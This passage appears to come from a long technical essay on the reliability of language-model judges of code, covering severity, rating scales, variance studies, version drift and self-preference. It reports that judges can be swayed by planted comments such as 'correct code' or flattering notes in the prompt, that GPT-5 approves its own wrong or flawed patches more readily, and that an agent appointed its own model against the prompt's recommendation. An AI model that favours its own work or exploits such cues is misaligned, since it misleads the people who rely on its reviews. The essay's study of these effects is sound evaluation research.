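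Among Jukiewicz's 18 judges, the share of half marks ranged from 4% (GPT-4.1 nano) to 51% (GPT-4o mini). The teachers' average and their share of full marks imply that they gave half marks about 18% of the time, and 14 of the judges did so more often. Severity explains some of this difference, since every judge had a lower average than the teachers and a stricter rater will turn some full marks into half marks. The judges vary too much for a team to assume either way whether its own judge overuses the middle of the scale.

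A judge whose scores follow a realistic distribution can still be inaccurate. In Wang and colleagues' study, simple formulas that measure how closely a program's text resembles a reference solution matched the true distribution better than most of the judges did. But among programs worth repairing, the formulas' scores were only weakly related to quality.

### Thresholds in the wrong order

Thresholds normally rise, so that each score is the most likely over some range of quality. If they are disordered, some scores are never the most likely. On a scale from 0 to 2 with thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5, a patch at 0 logits gets a 0 or a 2 with probability 0.38 each and a 1 with probability 0.23. Better patches are most likely to get a 2, and worse ones a 0.

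Sachdeva and Boudol found that when nine models rated hateful comments, the thresholds were in the right order for four of the survey questions but largely disordered for the questions on dehumanizing language, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two results are compatible if most comments either clearly call for violence or clearly don't. Raters can then agree on nearly every comment while using "disagree" and "neither" almost interchangeably.

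The questions may be more at fault than the models. The survey's developers had already reduced these three questions from five categories to two because human raters had trouble with five. Raters might have the same trouble scoring the correctness of code, since a patch that fails for numeric passwords has no obvious place between "works" and "doesn't work".

### Five, ten or a hundred points

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average model score and the average human score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, where 1 is perfect. Every scale allowed fractions, so the longer scales did not permit finer distinctions. The advantage of 0–5 was small, and 0–10 did best on open-ended chatbot questions. None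 of the six benchmarks is mainly about code, so this is weak evidence for choosing a scale for grading patches.

A longer scale also doesn't make a judge use all of it. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges crowded their scores near the top of both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale, which caused many ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two responses a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time.

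A judge's probabilities for each possible score sometimes contain information that its written score omits. Suppose it gives two patches a 3. For the first, it assigned a probability of 0.55 to a 3, 0.40 to a 4 and 0.05 to a 2. For the second, it assigned 0.55 to a 3, 0.05 to a 4 and 0.40 to a 2. The patches have the same written score, but their expected scores are 3.35 and 2.65. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines scores from several judges, raised its average rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.37 by using such expected scores alongside the written ones. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. A team can still approximate the expected score by running the judge repeatedly and averaging its scores, but only if they vary from run to run.

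### Pass/fail verdicts and merged categories

A pass/fail verdict has no middle category, so it can't show central tendency. In the direct model, the only threshold is zero, so multiplying it by ω changes nothing. A pass/fail judge can still be severe, and reducing the scale to two categories also loses information. In a Rasch model, the information a score carries about a patch's quality equals the variance the model predicts for that score. For the patch at 0.5 logits, this is 0.88 for an ordinary judge with five categories, 0.50 for the central judge and 0.24 for a pass/fail judge. A team would need almost four independent verdicts to learn as much as it would from one ordinary score, and about two to learn as much as it would from one of the central judge's scores.

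That calculation assumes the judge can distinguish five levels of quality, but Wang and colleagues' judges mostly could not. They usually recognised programs that deserved a 0, and they had moderate success at telling working programs from broken ones. But they were barely better than chance at telling a 5 from a 3 or a 4, or a small repair from a large one. Merging 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 and 5, would therefore lose little information. Merging also helps when thresholds are disordered, or when a category has too few scores to estimate its threshold.

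Merging adjacent scores does not help with a judge that gives nearly everything a 2 or a 3. On this scale, those two scores separate broken programs from working ones, and merging them would erase the distinction that matters most. A shorter scale does not prevent central tendency either, since GPT-4o mini had only three categories and still put half of the answers in the middle one.

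## Verdicts that change when the code's behaviour does not

A judge of correctness should give the same verdict to two programs that do the same thing, but model judges often don't. Their verdicts can change because of surface features of the code, accompanying remarks, or the judging instrument (the model version, the wording of its instructions, and chance variation between runs). A rater model can include each of these effects, but only if the grades come from a study design that separates them from code quality.

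### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem. They removed all comments and then tried six edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Six judges from 2024 and early 2025 saw only the task and the program. GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs changed as follows:

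| Edit | Accepts correct programs | Accepts wrong programs | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 84.6% | 39.2% | 0.45 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.51 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 0.43 |
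| An unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 0.45 |

These edits change the acceptance rates a lot but the Youden index only a little, so most of them act like a change in severity. The beginner's comment made GPT-4o 0.35 logits stricter on correct programs and 0.36 logits stricter on wrong ones. "Correct code" made it 0.76 logits more lenient on correct programs and 0.50 logits more lenient on wrong ones. Overall accuracy on an even mix of correct and wrong programs would hide most of these shifts, because the gains on one kind offset the losses on the other.

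An unsupported claim that code is correct can even help a judge that is too strict. Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 49% of the correct Python programs, and adding "correct code" to every program raised that share to 83.3%. It also accepted more wrong programs, but its Youden index still rose from 0.33 to 0.41.

Averaged over all judges and languages, comments describing the wrong task changed accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, the beginner's comment by 5.6, random names by 4.3 and an unused function by 3.1. A comment that misdescribes the code is a real fault, but it doesn't affect whether the program works. The average effect was about the same in every language, between 7.4 and 8.0 points.

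Adding one unused function to a program didn't shift verdicts in a consistent direction, but adding more did. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of the correct Python programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of the wrong ones, up from 36.5%. Longer random names also made it more lenient. Moon and colleagues can't say how much of the added leniency is due to length alone.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before scoring reduced the shifts but did not remove them. Comments describing the wrong task lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8, but "correct code" still raised it by 8.1 points, down from 8.4. Gemini also became stricter in general under the new prompt, accepting only 63.8% of the unedited correct programs.

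Current judges may do better, since Claude hardly reacted to harmless edits in the contest-code experiment described in the section on halo. But a small average shift can hide many individual changes. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) found this in models that write checks for circuit designs. Renaming the signals raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, yet the model now got wrong 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously got right.

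A facet model represents the effect of a surface feature as an interaction term, γⱼₛ for judge j and feature s. This term normally misses a preference that all the judges share. Grading some patches in two forms solves this, because both forms have the same θ, so any consistent difference in their grades must come from γ.

### Position and other cues in the request

The prompt around the code can also change the verdict. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 5,352 pairs of candidates from three tasks: writing code, repairing it and writing a unit test. They added a short note about each candidate to the prompt, for example that the first "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and the second is hesitant. The notes are not reliable evidence of which candidate is correct.

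Choosing between two candidates cancels a judge's severity, but it leaves two other terms:

log-odds of choosing the first = (θ₁ − θ₂) + πⱼ + γⱼ꜀

Here πⱼ is judge j's preference for the first position and γⱼ꜀ is the effect of note c. Showing each pair in both orders separates these terms from quality. Say that the correct candidate is better by d logits. The log-odds are then d + π + γ when it comes first and −d + π + γ when it comes second, so half the difference gives d and half the sum gives the total pull towards the first position. For the small open model Qwen3-4B on the code-writing task, the published accuracies imply these values:

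| Note about the first candidate | Chosen when correct | Chosen when wrong | Quality gap d | Pull towards the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 24.6% | 0.93 | −0.19 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 33.2% | 0.94 | +0.24 |
| A refined revision | 76.7% | 34.5% | 0.92 | +0.28 |
| Extended, detailed answer | 57.6% | 19.8% | 0.85 | −0.55 |

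The notes hardly affect how well the judge responds to quality. They shift its verdicts in one direction, and the note about a long answer shifts them against the candidate it describes. These values are rough because they treat all pairs as equally difficult and exclude roughly half of the cases, in which Qwen3-4B never gave a usable verdict.

With the note about tone, the choices of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, another small model, almost stopped depending on whether the code was correct. It chose the first candidate 92.6% of the time when that candidate was correct and 91.6% when it was wrong.

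A larger GPT model was also affected, though the evidence is harder to interpret. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the correct candidate first. The note about a refined revision raised its accuracy on the code-writing task from 80.0% to 89.2%, but a judge that simply preferred whatever the note praised would show the same gain. On unit tests, a note that the first candidate had rich formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. (Notes that name the author raise the separate problem of self-preference.)

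Teams often show each pair in both orders and combine the results, which cancels π. This doesn't cancel the effect of a note attached to the patch, such as an agent's description of its own work. If the statistical model has no term for the note, its estimate of the patch's quality will include that effect. The simplest protection is to keep such descriptions out of the judge's prompt, as Shen and colleagues did with their Django patches.

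Zhao and colleagues also ran each comparison twice with the same prompt and counted how often the two choices matched. With no note in the prompt, the figures were:

| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices between unit tests are about as repeatable as coin flips, which would match 50% of the time. The note about tone raised its repeatability on the code-writing task to 86.1%, but a strong bias can produce high repeatability as easily as careful reading can. A judge that ignored the code and randomly picked the first candidate 92% of the time would repeat its choice in 85% of cases.

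### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory extends this check from repeated runs to every condition that a team might reasonably have chosen differently. A generalizability study estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the code, the judge, the prompt wording, the run and the combinations of these. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how dependable an average score would be with different numbers of judges, wordings and runs.

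*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. Three models score each request five times with each of four prompt wordings.

| Source of variance | Component |
|---|---|
| Differences between the works | 1.089 |
| Severity of the wording | 0.053 |
| Severity of the model | 0.077 |
| Severity of particular wording–model combinations | 0.009 |
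| Work × wording | 0.052 |
| Work × model | 0.154 |
| Work × wording × model | 0.072 |
| Run, and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

A work × model component means that the models disagree about which works are better, even after allowing for how strict each model is. If the aim is to rank the works, only the last four rows count as error, because severity affects every work equally. With w wordings, m models and r runs of each combination, the error variance of the average score is

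E = 0.052/w + 0.154/m + 0.072/(wm) + 0.108/(wmr)

and the generalizability coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + E), where 1 is perfect. If the scores have to meet a pass mark, severity matters too. The three severity components then join the error, divided by w, m and wm, and the result is called the dependability coefficient.

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per work | For ranking | For a pass mark |
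|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Adding runs reduces only the last term of E, so one model with one wording could not get above 0.80 for ranking even with unlimited runs. Yet the usual check, agreement between the five runs of one model with one wording, gives a median of 0.93, because it counts the peculiarities of that model and that wording as quality.

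Kishore chose the variance components in the example, so they aren't evidence about real judges. Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays provides components for real judges, but none for wording. Differences between essays, including their topics, had a variance of 14,552 squared points. Differences in the judges' overall severity added 4,048, changes in severity between topics 245, disagreement about particular essays 3,471, and run-to-run variation 1,877. With these variances, an absolute score from one randomly chosen judge has a dependability of 0.60. Running that judge five times raises it to 0.64, while running five different judges once each would raise it to 0.88. A team that will always use the same judge could instead measure that judge's severity and subtract it.

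More runs help when a judge is noisy, but the amount of noise varies between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), variation between 50 runs on the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in two small GPT models' scores, compared with 7.8% for replication in Sunkavalli's data. A team should therefore run its own small pilot before choosing the number of runs. The pilot also needs more than a few models and wordings to estimate their effects with much precision. With three models, the 95% interval for model severity in Kishore's example runs from 0.02 to 4.14.

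### Stable scores that are still wrong

Dependability here measures only how reproducible a score is. When run-to-run variation is the only error counted, nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge.

The benchmark for accuracy on the English essays was the typical difference between the two trained human raters. The best judge's typical error against the human scores was smaller than that on only one of the four essay sets, even when averaging three runs was an option. On one of the other sets, its typical error was 3.54 points, while the human raters typically differed by 1.88.

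More runs could not have fixed this. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest judge on the Portuguese essays, had a typical error of 243 points after three runs. If its run-to-run variance is normal for the panel, unlimited runs would lower that to about 242. Most of the error comes from its severity, which is the same in every run, and from its consistent disagreements with the human scores on particular essays.

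A facet model has to keep those settled disagreements separate from chance:

log-odds of a pass = θₙ − αⱼ − ξₙⱼ

Every run of judge j on patch n shares the same ξₙⱼ, so more runs measure it more precisely but don't make it smaller. Sunkavalli's Rasch model instead had a facet for the run, which shows only whether, for example, second runs are stricter than first runs. Sunkavalli computed fit statistics from the first run alone because repeated scores of one essay by one judge are not independent.

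Leaving out ξ makes a score look more precise than it is. In Sunkavalli's data, even if one judge's overall severity were known exactly, treating that judge's five runs as five separate opinions would put the standard error of their average score at about 33 points, when it should be about 62.

### Prompt wordings as exam questions

Exam boards check whether different questions measure the same ability, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, check prompt wordings in the same way. They take one judge and one prompt, and make three variants with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. A graded response model then gives the probability that work n gets a score of at least k with wording v:

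P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵥ(θₙ − bᵥₖ)))

The quality θₙ is the same for all four wordings, but each wording has its own discrimination aᵥ and thresholds bᵥₖ. This model describes the probability of reaching a given score or higher, whereas the Rasch model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores.

Choi and colleagues derive two checks from it. The first is how much the wordings differ in the spread of quality among works that get the same score, for which they allow a coefficient of variation of up to 0.1. The second is marginal reliability:

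ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of each estimate)

They treat 0.7 as the minimum and say that a judge with a low ρ "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. Small edits affected GPT-4o mini's ratings of summary fluency much more than GPT-4o's (0.60 compared with 0.06 on the first check). These tasks involved text and images, not code, but a team could apply the same method to a code rubric.

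Zhu objects to the 0.7 cutoff because marginal reliability, like KR-20, depends on how much the works differ. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) describes marginal reliability as a version of the classical ratio of true variance to total variance. If a judge's error variance is 0.25 and the works' true quality has a variance of 1, the ratio is 0.80. If the same judge grades works whose true quality has a variance of 0.25, the ratio falls to 0.50, though the judge has not changed. The graded response model makes this harder to see because it puts every set of works on a scale with a spread of about 1, so a narrow range of quality appears as low discrimination and more uncertain estimates.

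The results of Choi and colleagues fit this objection. In yes/no ratings, all seven judges had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether chatbot replies were understandable, and between 0.70 and 0.73 on whether replies used the facts supplied. It seems more likely that most of the replies were equally understandable than that seven different models were all unable to judge understandability. A code judge would face the same problem with patches that have all passed the same tests, since those patches differ from each other much less than working patches differ from broken ones.

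Passing the cutoff doesn't show that a judge agrees with people either. Models judging images had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has no terms for position, length or self-preference. They treat a full rewording as a new instrument that needs its own check, whereas Kishore would count any wording that keeps the rubric, scale and descriptors the same as the same instrument. A team has to choose between these definitions before it can say how much wording matters.

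### New versions and repeated anchors

The severity differences between model versions in Sunkavalli's Portuguese data were all larger than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

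The changes have no common direction, even between successive versions of Sonnet, so a team can't predict the next one from the last.

A facet model needs a separate α for each version of a grading model. If Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shared one, a school that switched between them would see its students' scores fall by 0.74 standard deviations even though their writing had not changed. Adjusting each version against 100 essays with human scores removed the false decline on average, though any single adjustment was still off by about 7 points.

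A team can detect such a change by giving the same anchor essays to both versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests. The differences on individual essays had standard deviations between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. A change of 133 points is easy to detect with that much error, but Opus's change of 19 points took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

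Agreement with the human scores changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity but not agreement. Tracking agreement is therefore another, weaker way to notice a new version. With 20 essays, it caught the 133-point change 77% of the time, and it doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

The old version may be unavailable when a team needs it, as Sonnet 4 was in this study, so scoring the anchors in advance and keeping the results is safer.

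Pass/fail judges of code need more anchors, because only the patches whose verdict changes are evidence of a shift. If six verdicts change and all go from pass to fail, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 3%. With five, it is 6%. Suppose a new version is one logit stricter and the anchors are borderline patches that the old version passed half the time. The new version will pass 27% of them, so 20 anchors would produce only about five more failures than before, plus some random changes in both directions. Detecting the shift four times out of five would take about 70 such patches. Anchors that nearly every judge passes would be much less useful, because severity hardly affects their verdicts.

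Even a large set of anchors can only detect a change in the judge. If the coding agent improves and its mistakes become harder to spot, the judge's verdicts on the old patches will stay the same.

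## Judges grading code from their own model

Many teams use the same model to write and review code. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model beyond what quality explains. A judge that writes better code than other models should give its own code higher grades, so higher grades alone aren't evidence of bias.

A facet model can represent self-preference with the interaction term introduced earlier, using one value for each pairing of judge j and author a. For a pass/fail verdict on patch n,

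log-odds of a pass = θₙ − αⱼ − γⱼₐ

A judge with self-preference has a negative γⱼₐ, meaning extra leniency, for code by its own model.

### A worked example

Suppose models A, B and C each write patches, and each model judges all the patches. The table gives invented acceptance rates.

| | A's patches | B's patches | C's patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| Judge B accepts | 70% | 60% | 50% |
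| Judge C accepts | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Pass the tests | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Judge A accepts 86% of its own patches and an average of 65% of other models' patches, a gap of 21 points. Judge B has no gap, and judge C accepts its own patches 5 points less often than the others. Based on these averages, only A seems biased.

On patches by other models, each judge's acceptance rate drops by 10 points when the share of patches that pass the tests drops by 20 points. A's patches pass the tests 30 points more often than the average for B and C, which explains 15 points of judge A's 21-point gap and leaves 6 points of self-preference. C's patches pass 30 points less often than the average for A and B, so an unbiased judge C would accept them 15 points less often. Judge C accepts them only 5 points less often, so its self-preference is 10 points, the largest on the panel.

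### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate models' fair preference for their own answers from bias. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and could declare a tie. The tasks included MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with strengthened tests.

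When only one of the two programs was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 85% of the time. The researchers call this legitimate self-preference. But when its own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 63% of the time, which they call harmful self-preference. Across the 11 judges, the rate of harmful self-preference ranged from 40% to 68%. A model that codes well can score high on both measures because its own program is rarely the wrong one.

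Reasoning before the verdict lowered Qwen2.5-32B's harmful self-preference on the Python tasks from 50% to 30%. A reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B had a rate of 5%, but it was judging its own programs rather than Qwen's, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

A judge can choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. If it got the task wrong, the task is probably hard for it, and it may choose badly between any two answers. To account for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much more often the judge chose its own. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

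They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one with the Python tasks. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, with Gemma 2 9B still choosing its own inferior chatbot answers 22.9 points more often than other models' inferior answers.

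The control may remove too much. If two models make the same mistake, the judge may accept both answers for the same reason, and the subtraction then counts this as task difficulty. A team would merge the faulty patch either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Switching to a judge from another company should help if authorship is the problem, but may achieve little if the task is hard for every model.

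### Gold judgments and equal-quality pairs

Where no test can settle which answer is better, researchers need another measure of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the combined choices of three other models, which they call gold judgments. Their starting point is nearly the facet model above:

log-odds that the judge chooses its own answer = δ + b

Here δ is the true quality gap and b is the self-preference. An unbiased judge would have log-odds of δ alone. Their measure is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate.

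Qwen2.5-72B's chatbot answers had a gold win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%. Qwen's figure is higher than Llama's but below the gold rate, so Qwen does not appear to have favoured itself. The gold judgments agreed with human choices on 74% of 100 pairs, so they are a usable but imperfect reference.

Differences in win rates are hard to compare across pairs of models. A self-preference of 0.5 logits adds 12 points to the win rate when the answers are equally good, but only about 2 points when the judge's own answers are better by 3 logits. Incompetence can also look like bias. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, overrated its own answers by 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that guessed at random would choose its own answers half the time, so if those answers were better in only 8% of comparisons,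 it would overrate them by 42 points with no self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to eliminate the quality gap between paired answers. Two models score every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers pair only answers whose scores are within 0.25 points of each other. They count how often a judge chooses its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtract how often it chooses a designated answer in both orders when neither answer is its own.

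In a test of 20 judges on 100 tasks, only 3 of which involved code, eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others'. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229.

Because every other model takes a turn as the designated one, the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same answer in both orders. It corrects for inconsistent judges but not for a model whose style appeals to every judge. If all 20 judges liked LongCat's style, LongCat would appear to favour itself. Checking for this would require showing the same pairs to the other judges.

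### Judges of Java methods

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models write Java methods and judge their own, each other's and human-written ones. The bias coefficient is the share of methods a judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests. A judge that accepts 70 of 100 methods when 50 pass has a coefficient of +0.20. A judge with a coefficient of zero can still be inaccurate, since false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out.

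These are the coefficients for the five most reliable judges, with a simple average over the seven other models in the middle column:

| Judge | Own code | Other models' code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +0.41 | +0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.45 | −0.27 |

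Only GPT-4 Turbo overrated its own code significantly more than other models' code. Crupi and colleagues class this effect size as negligible, though a gap of 15 points would matter to a team that merges whatever its judge accepts. The other four judges overrated GPT-4 Turbo's code no more than other code, so it doesn't seem to mislead judges in general. Three of those four were harder on their own code.

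The judges' treatment of human-written code is more striking but harder to interpret. The researchers kept only tasks whose human-written method passed the tests, so the coefficient for human-written code is just the negative of the false rejection rate and can't rise above zero. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of these correct methods, while the published totals imply that it rejected only about a fifth of the correct methods written by models.

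Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Task difficulty is another possible reason. Models write correct methods mostly for the easier tasks, while the human-written methods cover all 184, including those that are hard to judge. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both a person and a model had solved. The judges are also old, and Farrag points out that newer models that reason before answering judge code better, so such effects are worth measuring again.

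### Style, labels and the judge's own earlier turn

A judge could favour its own model's code because of how the code is written, because the prompt names the author, or because the code appears in the conversation as something the judge wrote earlier. Testing each possible cause requires a different experiment.

To test the effect of style, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both chatbot answers in the same style. The self-preference of the base Llama 3.1 8B model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Code leaves less room for personal style than chatbot answers do, but models still differ in naming, comments and error handling.

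In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all differences in writing style by having ten models choose from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model chose 20 story elements, 30 times over, and then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. The models' choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify who made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings, and the largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6.

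The researchers then fitted a model much like a facet model, with terms for the judge's severity, the author's quality, the particular selection and whether the judge was rating its own work. The quality term accounts for cases like Kimi's, whose selections got high ratings from nearly every judge. The self term was 0.18 points across all ten judges and 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When the researchers let the self term differ between judges, its standard deviation was at least 0.41 points, so even with an average near zero, some judges probably favour their own work and others mark it down, as in the equal-quality pairs.

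Labels had a clearer effect. Calling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its rating by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points out of 10 overall, and feasibility ratings fell slightly.

Labels seem to matter less for code. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test in which two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 Python snippets of varying quality. Each snippet had a random label naming Claude, Codex or a human as its author, or no label. Claude rated code labeled Claude and code labeled Codex about equally. Codex rated code with its own label slightly higher than code with Claude's, and both agents gave their highest ratings to code labeled as human-written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) likewise reports that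 telling a model who had written an insecure patch typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of 10.

One explanation for the disagreement is that a judge can find evidence of quality in the code itself, while nobody can prove that a set of story elements is good. If so, labels may affect a judge's readability scores more than its correctness scores. Neither code experiment tested this. The wording also differed, and a judge may not treat "Claude", the name of a company's model, the way it treats "your own". With only 25 snippets, the test could also have missed a small effect.

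The same blog post reports a stronger bias when agents had to appoint a model to make decisions in tasks such as arbitration and patent examination. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, appointed Claude 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Without Claude Code's built-in instructions, the same model did so 7% of the time. A team that lets its coding agent set up the review may therefore get the agent's own model as judge without choosing it.

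The largest effects on code come from the judge's own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues asked models to write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate their correctness. In the baseline, the patch arrived in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, or in its next reply. The table gives the probability that a correct patch by GPT-5 gets a higher rating than a wrong one:

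| Judge of GPT-5's patches | New conversation | Next reply | Same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 became more lenient mainly toward its own incorrect patches. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this effect when the researchers inserted GPT-5's patches into the conversation as if Claude had written them. The leniency therefore seems to occur only when the judge actually wrote the patch and the patch appears in the judge's own turn. It appeared across several model families, though not for every model on every task, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it. In one setting, it made a judge five times as likely to approve a patch containing a planted security flaw.

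The score of 0.99 in a new conversation doesn't rule out self-preference there. A judge that added a point to all of its own patches, right or wrong, would still rank them correctly. The wrong patches were probably also easier to recognise as wrong than the ones Shen and colleagues used, which had all passed the benchmark's tests. Even so, starting a new conversation takes little effort and removes the largest effect in these studies. It also makes a trial on other models' patches a better guide to how the judge will grade its own.

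### What a facet model needs

With enough judges and authors, a facet model can estimate self-preference from the grades alone. In the worked example, judge C accepts A's patches 10 points more often than B's. If judge A saw the same difference, it would accept 80% of its own patches, 10 points more than its 70% for B's. It accepts 86%, so its self-preference is 6 points, the same answer as the test results gave. (A real analysis would do this in logits.)

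Estimating each judge's self-preference takes at least three judges crossed with three authors. With two of each, the calculation gives only the sum of the two self-preferences, so it can't show which judge is biased. The models should also come from different families, because a judge may favour code from models related to it. If A and B were from the same family and favoured similar code, judge B's leniency towards A's patches would make judge A's self-preference look smaller than it is.

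Reference labels are still necessary because an interaction term only compares the judges with each other. If judges B and C each accepted 10 points more of A's patches than they should, judge A would appear to have a bias of 4 points against its own code. The problem is larger for the human-written Java methods. Every judge underrated them, so a model fitted to the grades alone would rate them as poor code. Labels also help separate self-preference from general leniency towards capable authors, which would make a strong model look biased in its own favour.

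The term is best estimated separately for correct and wrong patches, because faulty code gets merged when a judge favours its own model's wrong patches. This requires a lot of patches. With three judges, three authors, 100 wrong patches per author and acceptance rates near 50%, the estimate for one judge has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if all verdicts are independent. A study of that size would detect a self-preference of 22 points four times out of five. Detecting a self-preference of 6 points equally often would take about 1,400 wrong patches per author, or somewhat fewer if the judges tend to agree about individual patches.

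Like severity, a judge's bias when grading its own model's code needs to be estimated again whenever the setup changes, including when the review moves from the conversation in which the agent wrote the patch to a new one.

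## Leniency that rises with the skill of the coding agent

A judge can also favour agents it has no connection with. Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* is the most direct test so far of whether a code judge's severity stays constant. The judges accepted wrong patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. A team that upgrades its coding agent but keeps the same judge could therefore mistake more convincing errors for better code.

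### Thirty-five agents and three judges

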